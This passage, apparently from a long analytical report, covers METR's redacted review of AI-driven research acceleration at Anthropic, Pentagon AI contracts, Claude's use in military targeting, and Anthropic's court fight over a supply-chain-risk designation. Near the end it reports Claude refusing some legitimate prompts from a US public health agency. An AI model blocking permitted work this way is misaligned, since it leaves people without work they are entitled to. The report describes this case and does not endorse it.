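Anthropic's best-known retreat came earlier, in February 2026, when it removed from its safety framework the commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published in June, points out that Anthropic loosened its promises in steps, each at a higher valuation and all while it was still private. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The essay treats the growing valuation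 as a cause. That is possible, but the valuation rose throughout the period, so any later change would have come at a higher valuation whatever its cause.

Over the same period, Anthropic gave outsiders more access to its internal evidence. METR had already read an unredacted Anthropic report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. By November METR had better terms, which still let Anthropic remove non-public information but allowed METR to tell readers about any removals and whether the missing evidence mattered.

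### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, two weeks before the listing, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

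METR's public estimate relies on a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic also supplied scores for unreleased models, which METR could place on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees first had access to them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

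METR concluded, based partly on evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

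Anthropic also withdrew from a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, midway through the project and before METR had reached a conclusion. This is harder to justify by the need to keep secrets from rivals, because METR could have published a rough percentage that revealed little about how to build a model. Anthropic may have had another good reason. But how much computing power a developer uses for safety is among the most useful facts for comparing it with others, and outsiders still don't know it.

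METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

### METR's criticism of the August risk report

In a public risk report under its safety framework in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under twofold, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it accepted that the true figure could plausibly be more than twofold.

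METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism seems fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public wording therefore sounded more definite than the evidence allowed.

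The wording mattered because it bore on whether Anthropic had reached its framework's threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

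The coming listing may have made Anthropic more cautious in August, if it feared that regulators or nervous investors would react badly to news of a crossed threshold. But investors betting on AI that improves itself might have paid more for the shares after such news. Anthropic may also have been responding to criticism it received before it sent in its draft prospectus. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

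The listing may even have led Anthropic to disclose more. Three days before METR published, Anthropic warned investors that the threshold might be near, and five days after METR published, it announced that it had met the threshold. A misleading prospectus carries more legal danger than a vague risk report, because investors can sue over it. METR's criticism and newer data could also explain the announcement, and all three may have played a part.

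### Why causes are hard to establish

The index covers only nine companies, too few for statistics to help much. The two public benefit corporations came first and second, which would happen by chance 1 time in 36. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, which would happen by chance 1 time in 126. By this reasoning, answering the survey predicts a good grade better than legal structure does. Answering probably does raise a grade a little, since it supplies evidence and is itself one of the indicators. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

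Founders also chose both their company's structure and its policies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, then set up a public benefit corporation, the Trust and a safety framework. They might have published the same framework as an ordinary company. Measuring what the Trust adds would require a comparison with a company that had similar founders but no such trust, and none exists. xAI was also once a benefit corporation, which is at least a reason not to give the legal form too much credit.

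The three highest scorers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also been the leaders in AI capabilities. A leader has more dangerous capabilities to test for, more money for testing and more attention from governments. It may also feel able to spend a few weeks on safety checks that a company trying to catch up would skip. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place shows that a company that is behind can improve its practices, but one company's progress is not enough to separate the effects of money, regulation and management.

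Another weakness of the three before-and-after cases is that none of them put new people in charge. OpenAI's nonprofit and Sam Altman kept their roles, Musk controlled xAI throughout, and Anthropic's founders kept most of the general vote when they sold shares. The cases can suggest what happens when a company changes its legal form or adds investors, but not what would happen if ordinary shareholders took control from a founder.

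### The case that structure matters

The best argument that governance structure matters is that it was designed for rare decisions. A trust or nonprofit that can replace directors might make no difference for years, then matter a great deal when managers want to release a dangerous model. Grades for routine testing and publishing would not measure this effect.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary years. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies that have published a whistleblowing policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a later version of Anthropic's safety framework that lets the Trust demand an outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. That gives people with no financial interest in the company a way to question its account of its own risks. However, METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports before the Trust had this power, so the power doesn't explain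 why the reviews began.

The dismissed researchers could have posted an open letter at any company, but OpenAI's structure also gave them an official committee to write to, with the power to halt a release. A much better sign of the committee's independence would be whether it investigates their complaint and publishes its findings.

### The case that competition makes owners act alike

Competition can explain why developers with such different owners have made similar retreats on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them. Two of the companies have a trust or nonprofit with power over the board,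 and two are part of listed businesses controlled by their founders. If ownership were the main influence, at least one of the four would probably have kept its promise.

Developers with different owners also leave out many of the same safety checks. The index found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers also cite their rivals when explaining their decisions. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because publishing it might speed up competitors, and Brockman justified six-month planning by calling two years "an eternity in AI".

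This argument explains the similarities better than the differences. Google and xAI compete for many of the same customers and staff, yet Google scored three times as high. Meta improved while xAI got worse. Competing developers evidently still have some choice, at least about measures that cost little relative to their budgets, such as publishing test results, answering evaluators or protecting whistleblowers. A developer that promised to stop training while its rivals continued could fall behind them, and none of these owners has so far been willing to keep such a promise.

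## What defence and intelligence work have developers taken on?

A government can influence a developer as a customer as well as a regulator. The best-documented government customer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to Fortune (2024), most of the US military's work with generative AI still seemed to be small projects and tests in November 2024. By September 2026 the military had used Claude in a war and was offering Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to its three million personnel and contractors. Outsiders know much more about which developers signed agreements than about how much they were paid.

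### The Pentagon's agreements

In this table, "committed" means money that the Pentagon has legally set aside for a contract, which officials call an obligation.

| Date | Buyer and developer | Ceiling | Known to be committed | Purpose | Classified systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pentagon AI office, OpenAI | $200 million | $2.0 million (by March 2026) | Prototypes for combat and office work | Added in February 2026 |
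| July 2025 | Pentagon AI office, Anthropic | $200 million | $2.0 million (by August 2025) | As above | No, but Claude was already on them through Palantir |
| July 2025 | Pentagon AI office, Google | $200 million | $2.0 million (by August 2025) | As above | Added in 2026 |
| July 2025 | Pentagon AI office, xAI | $200 million | $2.0 million (by August 2025) | As above | Added in February 2026 |
| October 2025 | US Cyber Command, OpenAI | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | "AI platform training" | Not disclosed |
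| December 2025 | Pentagon, Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gemini on GenAI.mil | No |
| May 2026 | Pentagon, eight companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AI for combat, intelligence and administration | Yes |
| August 2026 | Pentagon, OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | No |
| August 2026 | Pentagon, SpaceX (xAI) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Grok on GenAI.mil | No |

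The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the four 2025 awards and announced a ceiling of $200 million for each (CDAO, 2025), the figure used in news reports. But the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). HigherGov, a website that republishes federal procurement records, lists the same initial sum, $1,999,998, for all four awards. The fourth award is listed under AIQ Phase LLC. This is almost certainly an xAI entity, because the award's date, ceiling and purpose match those reported in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

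Together these commitments come to $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million in ceilings. By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The records for the other three date from August 2025, so they would not include any later payments.

The news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Later versions of the contracts added more products, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

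An amendment of 27 February 2026 extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It allows OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run combat operations. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section. A month after the amendment, OpenAI's public record still showed a total of about $2 million. Either the Pentagon had not yet paid for the classified work, or it was paying in a way the record doesn't cover.

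xAI had reached its own classified deal a few days before OpenAI. Then, on 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives no sums. It covers two security tiers, Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive systems. The eight companies are not eight rival model developers, since Oracle mainly supplies cloud computing and Nvidia is best known for chips. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth (Warren (2026)).

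GenAI.mil is a separate service for everyday, unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the only major commercial model on it from December 2025 until 31 August 2026. The Pentagon says 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents. These figures don't measure how much the service helped them. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, where the official had no way to build agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

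Some developers are also involved in weapons research. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. SpaceX and xAI entered, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). OpenAI has a smaller role through a successful entry led by the software company Applied Intuition, which plans to use an OpenAI model to translate voice commands.

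### Near-free offers to civilian agencies

Developers have offered their products to the rest of the US government for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would charge each agency $1 for ChatGPT Enterprise (GSA (2025)). Six days later Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and included Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI 42 cents.

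In September 2026, OpenAI replaced its offer with a multi-year agreement that also covers state, local and tribal governments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the agreement drops the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year in licence fees but would still pay for heavier use, so OpenAI could earn money from the deal if civil servants come to rely on ChatGPT.

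### Sales through other companies

Lists of government awards can miss a developer's sales when another company holds the contract. Suppose the Army pays a software company $50 million, and that company pays an AI developer $2 million to use its model. The public record may list only the software company.

In November 2024 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to the US military on Amazon's cloud through Palantir, which has approval for classified work. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer on the US government's classified networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024, a year before its own Pentagon contract. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Claude's wide use inside the Pentagon to the Palantir deal.

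The contracts held by these intermediaries are far bigger than the developers' own. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, give these examples:

- The Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement in 2025, worth up to $10 billion over ten years.
- Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a military cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion, of which the Pentagon had awarded $1 billion.
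- The same four companies and IBM share a cloud contract for intelligence agencies, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years.

Most of this money pays for storage, software and staff, and an unknown share reaches developers. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. Agencies that use it are Microsoft's customers, so OpenAI may not appear in any contract award.

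The official records are also hard to search. Poulson, an independent journalist, explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual purchasing rules. USAspending, the government's main spending website, doesn't list these agreements, and the government's other public database now requires users to log in. Poulson also found two false $1 subcontracts to OpenAI that a security researcher had inserted into official databases to expose a flaw. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that no sale took place, and published records may need checking.

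### Work for intelligence agencies

Outsiders know least about intelligence work, because agencies can classify some or all of what they spend on AI. Poulson reported that Anthropic had worked with the US Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. Anthropic openly offers its Claude Gov models to national security customers, but a product announcement doesn't show which agencies use them or how much they pay.

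OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, attracted little notice. It was 75% larger than the sum committed under OpenAI's better-known Pentagon award. The agreement was active in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had assured it that defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the agreement doesn't directly contradict that assurance. But Cyber Command and the NSA have long shared a commander, and outsiders can't tell how well the two keep their tools separate. Paul Nakasone, who used to lead both, sits on OpenAI's board. Poulson calls this a possible conflict of interest but gives no evidence that Nakasone influenced the Cyber Command agreement.

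In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked for the full terms of the eight classified agreements. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and whether the military uses AI to choose targets. The prices, the individual tasks and most of the safeguards are also still secret. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a list of tasks could help an enemy, but a yearly total for each developer seems less likely to do so.

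### Britain, France and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025. It covers secure cloud computing as well as AI, so its value isn't comparable with that of a contract for models alone. Palantir won a British defence contract worth about £240 million a few months later. Its software can run models from several developers, and it is unclear from the size of the award which of them will benefit.

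In December 2025, France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral. It gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, on infrastructure that France controls. The agreement sets the terms for later orders, and the ministry published no price. Mistral also works with Helsing, a German company that makes AI for weapons and military aircraft.

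Most of the evidence from China comes from procurement notices. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen notices from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. These notices show what the army wanted to buy, but not that DeepSeek sold it anything. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military contractor can download a model and build a product on it without paying or telling DeepSeek. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the procurement records of the army and its suppliers, but those mentions alone can't establish that DeepSeek's support was willing.

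### How much of developers' revenue comes from defence?

If the Pentagon had spent Anthropic's full $200 million ceiling within one year, that would have been about 0.3% of the company's annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. The $2 million that the Pentagon is known to have committed equals about 15 minutes of Anthropic's current revenue. OpenAI's two known agreements total $5.5 million, about 0.01% of its $50 billion annualised revenue.

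The award looked more important when Anthropic won it. The company's annualised revenue was then about $5 billion, so the full $200 million ceiling, if paid in one year, would have been 4% of sales. The ceiling has not changed since, but Anthropic's other business has grown more than tenfold.

Hidden sales would raise these percentages, but probably not by much. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has used Claude. That is $260 million a year over five years. Even if Palantir had passed all of it on to Anthropic, it would be 0.4% of Anthropic's current sales. Secret work would reach 5% of sales only if governments paid Anthropic about $3.4 billion a year, nearly four times what Palantir earned from US defence contracts in 2025.

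SpaceX is the exception, because it was already a large military supplier before it bought xAI. Mainly because of its satellites, it was among the top 40 US government contractors by defence revenue in 2025, and it was the youngest company in that group. SpaceX therefore has more to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI if it falls out with the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon spends very little on Grok.

### Why a small contract may still matter

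A developer might accept a small contract because it expects larger ones. US law lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition if the first award was competitive. The records list all four 2025 awards as competitive. According to The Intercept, the prototypes have already led to the tools on classified networks.

Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril show that a small defence business can grow into a large one. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Palantir's yearly defence revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. But the two are among the fastest-growing large contractors, so they are a poor guide to what a typical supplier can expect. Even $903 million would be only 1.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. For defence to rival its present business, a developer of that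 size would need to become a supplier on the scale of Lockheed Martin, which took in $76 billion.

Government work also gives a company security clearances and approved systems, which competitors need time to obtain. Under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could brief developers on military operations and threats and share its plans for adopting AI. A developer that knows these plans can build what the military will want before competitors hear about it.

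All four developers also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest because companies help to define the dangers of their own products. Developers know things about unreleased models that officials can't easily learn elsewhere, but the Pentagon could ask independent experts to check the companies' forecasts.

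Executives from OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab have joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. The Army says they play no part in its contracts with companies. The executives could still increase demand for their employers' products by persuading the Army to use more AI, and officers who rely on those products may be slower to support strict regulation. The evidence so far shows that defence work gives developers access, but not that any developer has used it to change a particular rule. Anthropic had the same access under its 2025 contract, but the Pentagon excluded it from military work in 2026.

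### Maven and the war on Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a trial of software that picks out people and objects in drone and satellite footage, and has since become a permanent programme. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, combines data from satellites, radar, mobile phones, social media and other sources. Commanders use it to see the battlefield, find possible targets and choose among them. A language model such as Claude is one part of the system, useful for searching and summarising large amounts of intelligence.

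The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for work including "target identification". Hegseth had already ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. Toh and Ayoub also describe Claude's use in the January attack on Venezuela, in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro.

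On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Intercept's later report counts 120 dead schoolchildren, while Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives a total of at least 175 dead. Both figures could be right if the higher one includes adults.

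Turse attributes the strike to a US "targeting error". According to Poulson, CNN concluded that the error came at least partly from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still classified the school as a military site. Newsweek also cites US officials who blamed a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI.

Claude may have had nothing to do with the strike on this target. It may have repeated the outdated classification in a summary, as a human analyst using the same database could have done. Or it may have recommended the site, or made a weak case for striking it look stronger. Even in the first two cases, AI could have contributed indirectly by speeding up the campaign, if that left people less time to check each target. The known use of Claude in the war doesn't establish which of these happened.

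Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part. He also said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. His uncertainty is plausible, because a developer usually can't see how people use its model on a classified network that another company runs. That lack of access also means Anthropic can't check whether its model contributed to the deaths. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has a financial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't test it without the system's records.

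The Pentagon is in the best position to answer. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Useful findings would include which records the analysts and the software consulted, whether a model recommended the target, and how long a person spent checking it.

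By September the Pentagon had moved Maven from Claude to other models. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. If a similar strike happened now, OpenAI and SpaceX would face the questions Amodei could not answer.

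## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what have the courts decided?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company insisted on barring two uses of Claude and refused to allow every use the law permits. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California set aside one designation as retaliation for speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which still keeps Claude out of military work.

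### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the US military were looser than those for its commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

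The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes lethal autonomous warfare as warfare in which a model could identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for this, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, a model could read every record an agency lawfully holds about Americans, even if there are too many for its staff to read.

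Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while these limits were in force.

### From contract talks to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later testified that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had proposed letting the military go beyond a limit if it called the company in real time for permission.

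Another disagreement followed the raid on Venezuela on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as this raid. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

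On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei argued for limits on military AI in an essay in January and a New York Times interview on 12 February.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier could have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies.

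He also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make companies put national-defence orders first. In arguments collected by the Foundation for American Innovation, Dean Ball called this the "quasi-nationalization" of a developer. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea of forcing Anthropic to comply, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site.

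Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

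About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. It would also have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are military contractors and supply much of its computing power.

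The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and also applied the ban to contractors. The D.C. Circuit dates this order to 6 March and the California court to 5 March.

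The talks did not produce a deal, and in June the White House used another power, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models (Brown, 2026, *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*).

### What the two laws allow

Hegseth used a 2010 law on military systems (section 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713). Lawyers call both laws by these US Code section numbers.

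| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
| Effect on the supplier | No contracts or subcontracts for those systems | No contracts with the agency |
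| Effect on contractors | Cannot use the supplier as a subcontractor on those systems | Cannot use the supplier to perform the agency's work |
| Main safeguards | A finding that nothing less intrusive would do, and an explanation to Congress | The same finding, and a chance for the supplier to respond, which an urgent threat can delay |
| Anthropic's designation | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

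Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors from using Claude for unrelated business. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, explains that the Justice Department accepted this for section 3252. The department even accepted that a contractor could use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon banned that by other means.

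Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic sued in both California and the D.C. Circuit on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, and the administration removed its labels from Anthropic and allowed officials and contractors to use Claude again, according to Broadband Breakfast. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic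 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The California ruling: punishment for speech

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly.

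Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. This point is weaker than the others, because Hegseth had changed the policy in January and a customer can reasonably decide it needs new terms.

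The government hurt its case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had signed. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it hostile. She cited news reports that the Pentagon's National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

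Courts give the government more freedom when it chooses its own suppliers than when it regulates the public. Lin held that a ban on all business with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's announcement.

Her second ground was that the government had given Anthropic no warning or chance to reply. A reply might have corrected the technical mistake behind Michael's main fear. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. To change it, Anthropic must train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone installs it.

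Michael repeated his claim in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one a week later. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that this is true of many software suppliers, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

She also found that section 3252 covers covert attacks by adversaries, so it does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth had told Congress that nothing less intrusive would work, but he had not described any alternatives he had considered. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the official in charge of intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic.

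Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it fully enough. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit majority: influence over a model is itself a risk

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, relied on the wider wording of the 2018 law, under which "any person" who may "manipulate" a product can be a supply-chain risk. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he accepted that the company's intentions might be noble.

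The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that those refusals can deny the Pentagon a function it wants. It concluded that Anthropic therefore manipulates the product in the sense the law describes, even if Anthropic does so openly.

Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority thought this did not solve the problem, because the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training.

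According to the D.C. Circuit, Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one well-documented case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The case shows that a built-in restriction can block legitimate work, but it's weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct the military on purpose.

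The majority also found that Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude before choosing "a clean break". It held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the evidence, responded to it and failed to change his mind. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received the determination only on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. On 3 June, he refused to reconsider. But an official who has announced that his decision is final may be harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided. Lin rejected the same harmless-error argument in her case for a similar reason.

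The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is speech protected by the Constitution. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

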